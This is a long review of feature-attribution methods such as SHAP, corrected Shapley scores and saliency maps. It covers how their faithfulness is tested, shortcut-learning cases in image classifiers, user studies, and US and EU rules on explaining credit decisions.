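Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, collect several definitions of an irrelevant feature. A feature may count as irrelevant if the model's output doesn't depend on it, either anywhere or near one particular input. It may also count as irrelevant if it is statistically unrelated to the outcome, or if it adds no information once the other features are known. Other definitions require that leaving it out doesn't worsen the best possible predictions, or that changing it in the world doesn't affect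 the outcome. They regard these as different questions rather than competing estimates of one quantity, and argue that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods target the same question. They also point out that a method can be perfectly stable even when it consistently measures the wrong thing.

This reply defends the Shapley value as a measurement but not the way people read it. A loan officer who sees a zero next to "guarantor" will assume that the guarantor made no difference. Štrumbelj and Kononenko encouraged this reading when they introduced the method, by taking a zero to mean that a feature had no influence on the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in research that relies on SHAP. That seems right for studies that treated a zero as proof of irrelevance, but the counterexamples are no reason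 for concern about studies that only measured how far features move predictions from the average.

The logical definition also has a weakness, because it counts a set of features as sufficient only if no combination of the other features can change the prediction, even a very unlikely one. If an applicant's rating would fall only for someone who is 22 and has spent 25 years in the same job, age and years in the job both count as relevant.

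### Corrected scores

The 2025 paper by Létoffé and colleagues keeps Shapley's formula and changes only the value function. For a set of features *S*, it is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The features are then like voters, and a sufficient set is like a coalition with enough votes to pass a law. In the rating example, adding the guarantor to any set makes it sufficient and adding home ownership never does, so their scores are 1 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this value function, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on which numbers stand for the classes, so the two student trees get the same scores.

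The corrected values that give this guarantee can be harder to compute. For some kinds of logical circuits, an algorithm can compute ordinary Shapley values in a reasonable time, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tested a fix that takes less computation. They replaced the model's output with 1 if it matched the original prediction and 0 if it didn't, then ran the ordinary SHAP software. On six small decision trees from earlier work on the problem, with 112 inputs in total, standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. But this fix carries no guarantee. If a model's output is already yes or no, the replacement makes no real difference, and the counts above show that such models have the same problem.

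Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, consider the corrected scores too coarse, because a set of features that almost guarantees the prediction counts for no more than an empty one. In their three-feature example, changing any single feature leaves the prediction the same, but changing two can alter it. The prediction changes for one input that differs in features 1 and 2, four that differ in features 1 and 3, and two that differ in features 2 and 3. Fixing any two features guarantees the prediction, so the all-or-nothing value function gives each feature a score of 1/3.

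Their new value function gives a set of features partial credit for the altered inputs that it rules out. Fixing feature 3 rules out six of the seven, fixing feature 1 rules out five and fixing feature 2 rules out three. The resulting Shapley values are proportional to these counts, with 1 for feature 3, about 0.83 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2. An algorithm can compute these values efficiently for decision trees.

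For larger models, the 2026 paper by Létoffé and colleagues describes nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the all-or-nothing scores by sampling orders of features. It checks a sample of inputs rather than every possible one, and treats a set of features as sufficient if all the sampled rows that match the applicant on those features have the same prediction. The guarantee then covers only the sample. If the sample is the training data and nobody else in it has exactly the applicant's income, income alone counts as sufficient.

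Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top three features. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers, 0.5 to 0.7 on two small artificial datasets, between 0.05 and 0.43 on the other seven tabular datasets, and 0 on the digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools is too sweeping for the small datasets but fair for most of the others. Because the tools estimate different quantities, the low overlap shows that the choice of definition matters a great deal for realistic models, but not which ranking is better.

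Corrected scores don't solve the recourse problem. They show which features help keep the prediction unchanged, but they are never negative and don't show the direction of a feature's effect. An applicant who learns that the card balance has a high corrected score still doesn't know whether to raise or lower the balance.

### Asking the model directly

The lender can answer many of these questions more simply by changing the input and running the model again, which takes one prediction per question. To find out what the model would output for a balance of $6,000, the lender can enter $6,000. To find out whether home ownership matters to an applicant with a guarantor, the lender can change the home ownership entry and see whether the rating changes.

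Checking a whole range of values takes more queries and a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any increase in a feature of up to 5% of its range changes the output by at least 1 percentage point. If the output could jump anywhere, no finite number of queries would settle this. But if it can change by at most 1 point for each 1% of the range, a change of 1 point means that the output differs from its original value over a stretch at least 1% wide. Each random query within the 5% interval has at least a one-in-five chance of landing in that stretch, so eleven queries will find a difference with a probability of at least 91%. If the output is constant over the interval, the queries will find no difference, so the test never raises a false alarm.

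Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the chance of missing a change shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. They also note that the impossibility theorem still holds for models with a limit on how fast their output can change, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail under conditions where direct queries succeed.

However, the number of predictions needed rises steeply when several features may change together. For ten features, with the same limits of 5% and 1%, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect a change more than 90% of the time. That is a lot for one question, although an exact marginal SHAP explanation with ten features and 100 background rows takes about five times as many. Other methods search more efficiently, for example by looking for the smallest blurred area that changes an image's label,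 but it is unclear which questions they are guaranteed to work for.

A direct query also requires the lender to specify which features may change, by how much, and what counts as a different result. Scores are popular partly because they seem to make this unnecessary. They can still suggest which features to test first, and researchers have measured how well they do this by planting spurious features in training data.

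Finally, a query should describe a change that the applicant could make. Someone who pays off a card with a personal loan lowers one balance and raises another, and closing the card afterwards may shorten the recorded credit history. The lender should run the model on the whole file as it would look after those steps, instead of changing only the card balance.

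## How well attributions find what a classifier relies on

A lender that uses scores to choose which features to test needs the scores to be faithful, meaning they match what the model relies on. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect. A map that highlights the lungs on a chest X-ray looks plausible even if the model used the hospital's label in the corner. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly because nobody has a list of what a trained network relies on.

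### Deleting the top-ranked features

The simplest test deletes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output falls. An insertion test does the reverse, adding the top features to a blank input. For text, researchers often report comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability when the top words are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only the top words remain. A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

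Deletion produces inputs unlike the training data, and this alone may lower the model's output. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. An image classifier was right 76.7% of the time on intact photographs, but only 0.5% of the time after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant colour. A new model trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the useful information.

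The remove-and-retrain test deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image and trains a new model on the result. If the pixels mattered, the new model should be much less accurate. On three large image collections, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals) did no better than choosing pixels at random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similarly poor result for Deep SHAP. A model retrained without the 70% of pixels that Deep SHAP ranked highest was as accurate as the original.

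However, the scores explain the original model, not the retrained one. If a lender's file lists income in two columns and the original model uses only one, a retrained model can switch to the other and keep the same accuracy, even though the score was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The test also favours blurry maps. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a model can recover from scattered gaps more easily than from one large hole. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from photographs of birds. Retrained models reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, yet it improved the test result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Deep SHAP's poor result may therefore be partly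 due to its scattered pixel scores.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo et al. (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and recomputed its attribution maps. A map that stays the same after this can't show what the model learned. In a second test, they trained a model on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained model.

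Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps however many layers were randomised, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network to mark the broad regions that support a class. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores soon became unrelated to the original signs, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible, so a person looking at the map could easily have missed the change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that a version of SHAP for neural networks responded to randomised weights.

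Passing a sanity check shows only that a saliency map depends on the model in some way. Failing isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested methods on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed too.

### Planting a cue

A researcher can also train a model with a known shortcut, for example by adding a mark to the training images of one class. Adding the mark to other images then shows whether the model uses it, and the researcher can check whether the attribution finds it. This test comes closest to having a known right answer, but planted marks may be easier to find than natural shortcuts, especially for someone who already knows where they are.

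Classifiers suit all these tests. The output to explain is a single number, and the set of features stays the same while the researcher changes their values. Predictions take little enough compute to repeat many thousands of times, and researchers can use labelled data to see when the model is wrong.

### Shortcuts that attribution exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success. The researchers examined a classifier that accurately recognised horses in a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. In some horse pictures, LRP highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures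 had a tag there naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the evidence for "horse" became much weaker, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Sorting many attribution maps into groups with similar patterns revealed a second shortcut that people had missed when inspecting the maps one at a time. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added at the image borders. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

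DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced several published systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The training images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. Attribution maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and these markers looked different in the two sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed in the expected direction. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect.

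In this case, the models had already lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals before the maps gave any warning, and the maps helped to explain the loss. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too, such as the patient's position, and attribution may be more useful in those cases.

Attribution can also reveal shortcuts in a model that supplies features to a classifier. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images without diagnostic labels. Using attribution, they found that it treated two COVID-19 X-rays as similar because of text printed on both. A classifier built on the model was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients from one of the two data sources.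 With the same method, they found that a general-purpose image model matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo. Adding the logo to all the truck pictures in a test set lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%.

In these cases, a map suggested a shortcut and a separate test supported it. Without such a test, the shortcut remains a hypothesis. For example, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight heart-monitor wires and annotations, and describes them only as possible signs of a shortcut.

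### A watermark that always lights up

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question whether the horse map showed what the classifier had learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 pictures. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They then added the watermark to test pictures and applied five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP.

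The first group of networks did use the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was no longer linked to dogs. But the maps looked similar for all three groups, with the watermarked area getting about twice the average importance. For Gradient SHAP, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 63% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been linked to dogs or spread evenly in training explained only 2%.

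Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. This left the pictures and the networks' accuracy almost unchanged, but Gradient SHAP now gave the area less importance with the bright watermark than without it. This is probably because Gradient SHAP, like Integrated Gradients, gives small scores to pixels with values near the baseline.

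Attribution methods may be right to assign some importance to an uninformative watermark. The networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when watermarks appeared, so the watermark did affect their output. A network trained on watermarks spread evenly across classes may also use those pixels to infer what lies underneath. The study shows that a highlighted mark is poor evidence that the model has learned to associate it with a class, but it tested only one type of network and used the attribution methods' default settings. The horse finding still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues moved the tag and saw the classifier's answer change.

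### Cues that nobody suspects

In most planted-cue tests, the researcher knows where to look, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it switched more than 85% of other images to the class paired with it, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

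They tested four gradient-based methods, but not SHAP. Their similarity measure is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones, and they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Method | Map of a model that uses the tag, compared with the tag alone | Map of a model that ignores the tag, compared with the tag alone | Maps of the two models, compared on untagged images |
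|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column shows that the methods can find a visible cue when the user supplies an image that contains it. The second shows that they also often highlighted the tag for models that did not use it. All four methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

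The last column represents a user who has only untagged images. A high value means that the faulty model's maps look normal, as they did for guided backpropagation. Maps from the other three methods were only weakly similar to a clean model's, so a user could notice some difference. But a hospital usually has one model and no clean copy to compare it with, and a difference on untagged images wouldn't identify the tag as its cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

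Adebayo and colleagues (2022) also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Ratings ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". Among participants who hadn't been warned about spurious cues, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Even participants who had been warned gave it a 3 with SmoothGrad. They rejected it only with a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a model relies on concepts the user named in advance.

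Some methods look for shortcuts without relying on people to notice odd maps one by one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the scores for each type of object across many images, which revealed a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. *RoentMod* (2025) edits chest X-rays to test for shortcuts directly, so experts don't have to review large sets of maps.

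### Plausible maps and wrong diagnoses

Hospitals might also hope to treat a map that highlights the wrong place as a reason to distrust the diagnosis. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each network, at that hospital and at sites in Stanford and Hanoi. For each finding a network reported, they measured how concentrated the attribution was on the chest.

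For one of the networks, they compared this measure with the network's own confidence as a way to tell correct findings from false ones. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Site | Grad-CAM concentrated on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

SHAP scored 0.45 at the training hospital and 0.56 in Hanoi. Combining the Grad-CAM measure with confidence hardly helped anywhere, and in Hanoi it made the error detector worse, because the detector had learned from the training hospital's data that predictions with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. The Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight-randomisation test but were still of little use for detecting errors.

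These results are consistent with the maps being faithful. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false diagnosis, like a correct one, comes from strong apparent evidence in the chest. A faithful map would then highlight the chest in both cases.

### Preferences for words and positions

Text allows a cleaner test, because researchers can write inputs that contain no information about the label. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated random sequences of 20 tokens, in one case only full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, as classifiers on these sequences, ten times each. The classifiers performed at chance level, as expected. If attribution scores did not depend on position, the highest-scoring token would be equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions.

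They measured how far each method departed from this on a scale from 0, no preference, to 1. For the full stops and commas, the results include:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence in ModernBERT. Integrated Gradients had less position bias but favoured full stops over commas. The methods were applied to the same models, so at least part of these differences must come from the methods. The two columns for LIME show that the models contribute too.

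Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the problem, because removing tokens hardly affects a model that has learned nothing, so both scores were close to zero for every method. The preferences for certain positions were generally smaller on a real task, recognising statements about cause and effect, which the models did almost perfectly. Kamp and colleagues put three causal sentences in every possible order and checked which one contained the highest-scoring word. For ModernBERT, the departure from an even spread across positions was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with Partition SHAP. A lender therefore has most reason to doubt word scores when the classifier performs poorly.

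The type of data also affects how easily people can check the scores. In a table, "income" means the same thing in every row, and the lender can change that entry alone. A pixel has no fixed meaning, so people interpret whole regions, and bright or sharp-edged regions tend to get high scores. Words have meanings, but removing one can make the sentence nonsensical. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments partly fit this pattern, because the few methods that beat guessing did so only on tables. The planted-cue studies above used only images, so their false-alarm rates may not apply to tables.

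### Using a model that needs no explainer

For tabular data, an alternative to post-hoc attribution is to use an interpretable model. Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Rudin also argues that interpretable models are often just as accurate when the columns are meaningful. In her example, a few short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

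The accuracy of additive and complex models has to be compared on each dataset, which a lender can do by training both and testing them on held-out loans. If the additive model does as well, the lender can read its curves directly and has little need for SHAP. Using an interpretable model instead is harder with photographs, where a readable rule about individual pixels would be useless. It also doesn't help an auditor or a hospital that has to assess a system someone else has built. An interpretable model can still learn a shortcut, so a person has to decide whether, for example, its weight on postcode is acceptable.

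### When an attribution is good evidence

Suppose the lender keeps its complex model and suspects that the model treats certain postcodes as a sign of default. Following the advice of Adebayo and colleagues (2022), the lender should compute attribution scores for the predicted risk of default, which the shortcut would raise, using applicants who live in those areas. It should then train a comparison model on data in which the postcodes have been shuffled. If postcode scores as high in the comparison model, the original score is little evidence of what the first model learned.

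The lender should also change the postcode in many files and measure how much the predictions change, then do the same with another column as a control. If postcode scores highly in the original model but not in the comparison model, and changing it moves the predictions more than changing the control column does, the lender has good evidence that the original model relies on postcode.

A low score for postcode is weaker evidence that the model ignores it. The files examined may not include the affected areas, or a correlated column such as branch office may carry the same information. The lender would have to test those possibilities separately.

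## Whether the explanations help the people who receive them

Suppose the lender now has good evidence that its model relies on postcode. Whether the evidence helps someone depends on what they need to do. A developer wants to find and fix faults in the model. The loan officer wants to make better decisions than she would from the model's prediction alone. A rejected applicant wants to find a mistake in their file or learn what would change the decision, and a regulator wants to know whether the lender followed the law.

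A faithful explanation can still help none of the people who receive it. For example, an applicant who has missed two payments might get an explanation with the line "missed payments: +6 points". The developer expected this, and the loan officer had already seen the missed payments in the file. The applicant can't undo them, and the regulator learns nothing about how the lender treats other people.

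The evidence is most encouraging for developers. In the horse and X-ray cases, attribution led researchers to suspect a fault, and they had access to the model and time to test their suspicions. Attribution maps were less helpful to the people who rated the faulty dog-breed classifier, making them only somewhat more cautious.

Attributions may do little to help someone decide individual cases, because they show what led to a prediction whether or not the prediction is right. They can still help a loan officer who knows something the model doesn't. If she knows that one of an applicant's missed payments was the bank's own error, she can infer from a high attribution score for missed payments that the predicted risk is probably too high.

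### A controlled study of case reviews

In the 2017 SHAP paper's user study, Lundberg and Lee told online participants the rules behind a sickness score and a cash prize, and asked them to divide each number among the inputs that produced it. They assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. The study did not test whether explanations improve decisions. A loan officer doesn't know the model's rule, and an explanation that matches her intuitions might not help her decide better.

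Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured decisions by having 37 people review cases from five datasets, which covered pregnancy risks, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. The fraud data came from a real payment system. For each case, participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The study recorded 3,735 reviews.

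The explanations came from eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in absent features. All were shown in the same layout, with the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attribution scores, and short automatic sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the case's other values. Each participant saw different versions in random order, without knowing which version they were seeing. For comparison, they also reviewed some cases with no explanation.

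The results below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. They compare accuracy and confidence against no explanation, and clarity against the average explanation.

| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal, whole past cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
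| Marginal, each value from a different case | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a chosen prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Past cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. For someone with an even chance of giving a higher confidence rating, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises that chance to 61%. The explanations didn't reliably save time either. When they used zeros as the baseline, the typical review took about 16% longer than with no explanation.

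### Does more confidence mean overconfidence?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the study reports overall accuracy and confidence rather than whether explanations led people to accept more of the model's wrong predictions. Confidence could also rise without accuracy improving if people had been too unsure of their correct decisions.

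The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the conditional version, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.4. If reviewers would otherwise be right 80% of the time, their accuracy with this explanation could be from about 73% to 85%. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but a bank that reviews millions of transactions might care about a benefit too small for the study to detect.

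More worryingly, the two versions that most increased people's confidence often ranked the wrong feature first, even by their own definitions. To produce all eight versions quickly and in the same way, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the scores, as FastSHAP does. With zeros as the baseline, the networks' top feature matched that of long Kernel SHAP calculations 90% of the time. For the two versions that raised confidence most, the match was only 63% (the conditional version) and 53% (the version based on altered cases).

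Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew machine learning well, but for four of the five datasets, fewer than 14% of participants said they knew the subject. This matters because an explanation is most useful to people who can compare it with their own knowledge. The study also took place in a controlled setting, so it can't show whether analysts learn over months which explanations to trust.

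Five of the seven authors list Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, as an affiliation. The main finding is unfavourable to a feature that such companies offer, which makes a bias towards that feature less likely. The fraud data are not public, but the study's review records and the rest of its data are, so others can check the analysis.

### Quality metrics and clarity

Developers often choose an explanation method by its results on automatic tests, such as the deletion and insertion tests. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that better results on these tests did not go with greater clarity or confidence for the people who received the explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings for confusion to the version with zeros as the baseline, which did best on the deletion test, and the version using past cases with predictions in a chosen range, which did best on the insertion test.

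Concentrating the credit on a few features didn't help either. It was associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that it makes an explanation easier to understand. But the screen always showed four features, so participants never had to read a long list. The result might be different for an interface that shows all 54 features of the fraud model.

The automatic tests are still useful because they are meant to measure faithfulness, which a reviewer can't judge from a bar chart. A lender needs to test explanations for both faithfulness and clarity, and then measure separately whether decisions improve.

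### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons for rejecting an applicant, whether or not the reasons help. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to state the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Writing that the applicant failed to reach a passing score isn't enough.

*Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons it gives. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score.

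The choice can change the main reason. Here is an invented example, with a pass mark of 90 and an applicant who scored 65:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 55 | 38 |
| Card balances | 25 | 40 | 39 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 17 |

This person's largest shortfall is 25 points on payment history when compared with all applicants, but 14 points on card balances when compared with those who just passed.

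For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed. The two averages correspond to two sets of background data, so a lender with a more complex model could run SHAP with either group as the background. The CFPB also accepts other methods if they give substantially similar results, but a complex model has no separate points for each factor, so there is nothing to compare the SHAP scores with directly.

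The commentary requires the reasons to relate only to factors the system scored. Marginal SHAP meets this condition, but conditional SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to a column the model doesn't use, so a letter based on conditional scores might state a false reason.

The lender must also disclose every main reason, even one whose connection with credit risk is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. If postcode was a main reason, the letter has to include it. The lender can't easily guarantee a complete list when the top features change from one run to the next. The CFPB adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so the lender has to cut the list, possibly between two features with almost equal scores.

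SHAP also can't supply reasons that come from outside the model. If the lender automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the letter must name the bankruptcy. If the applicant passes the model's test and the loan officer then rejects the application on her own judgement, the reasons must come from what she reviewed, and the model's SHAP scores are irrelevant even if they are accurate.

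The law doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". SHAP scores don't show which way to change a feature, but this is therefore no legal obstacle to using them. The stated reasons can still help an applicant find an error, for example if the notice lists "missed payments" and they have never missed one. But an applicant who reads "card balances" doesn't learn what balance would have been low enough.

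### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a model if its complexity kept them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

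The agency withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also planned to cut back enforcement, and left open whether it would reissue some of the documents.

Lenders must still give accurate reasons. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), withdrawing the circular did not change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations, and lawyers can still use the circular's reasoning in court. A lender that relies on SHAP therefore still has good reason to validate it. For example, it could replace a rejected applicant's value for each stated factor with the comparison group's typical value and check that the predicted risk falls.

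An amendment to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a rejection. One, which might affect what a regulator looks for in a model, removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. An audit showing that a model's use of postcode harms one group more than others therefore carries less legal weight under this regulation than before, although the audit's findings are unchanged.

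### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law gives people a right to understand certain decisions, and that right is harder to satisfy with a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

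The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

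The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. SHAP scores don't contain this information, as the credit-card example showed, so a lender would have to change the entries and run the model again.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them and rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. SHAP scores may help identify the main elements, but they don't show the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it or how often she does.

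In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and changed the timetable for these rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses for which the high-risk obligations start later. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the start was delayed by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

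It is less clear when people can use Article 86, which is separate from the main list of obligations for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), an overview by the law firm Steptoe, explains that dates not specifically amended stay the same. If the amendment did not change Article 86, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, more than a year before lenders must meet the obligations for the systems it covers.

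### Language models as narrators

A list of SHAP scores is hard for most applicants to read, so a lender might ask a language model to turn it into a letter. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested part of this idea on LendingClub loans with 24 features. They used three language models and two models that predict default, a logistic regression and a large set of decision trees.

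In the first test, the language models had to copy a ranked list of features. They made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in a feature's name. They didn't have to write any sentences about the ranking, so a letter could still name the right features but get the direction of an effect wrong or present a correlation as a cause.

In the second test, the language models saw the borrower's file and the predicted risk, but no scores, and had to name the four most important features. These are the average shares of SHAP's top four that they found for the decision trees:

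| Language model | Without examples | With two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would find 17% of the correct ones on average. The worked examples helped more with the logistic regression, where GPT-4-turbo's score rose from 20% to 52%. Geng and colleagues suggest that two examples teach a language model more about a simple additive rule than about decision trees, whose important features vary from one borrower to the next.

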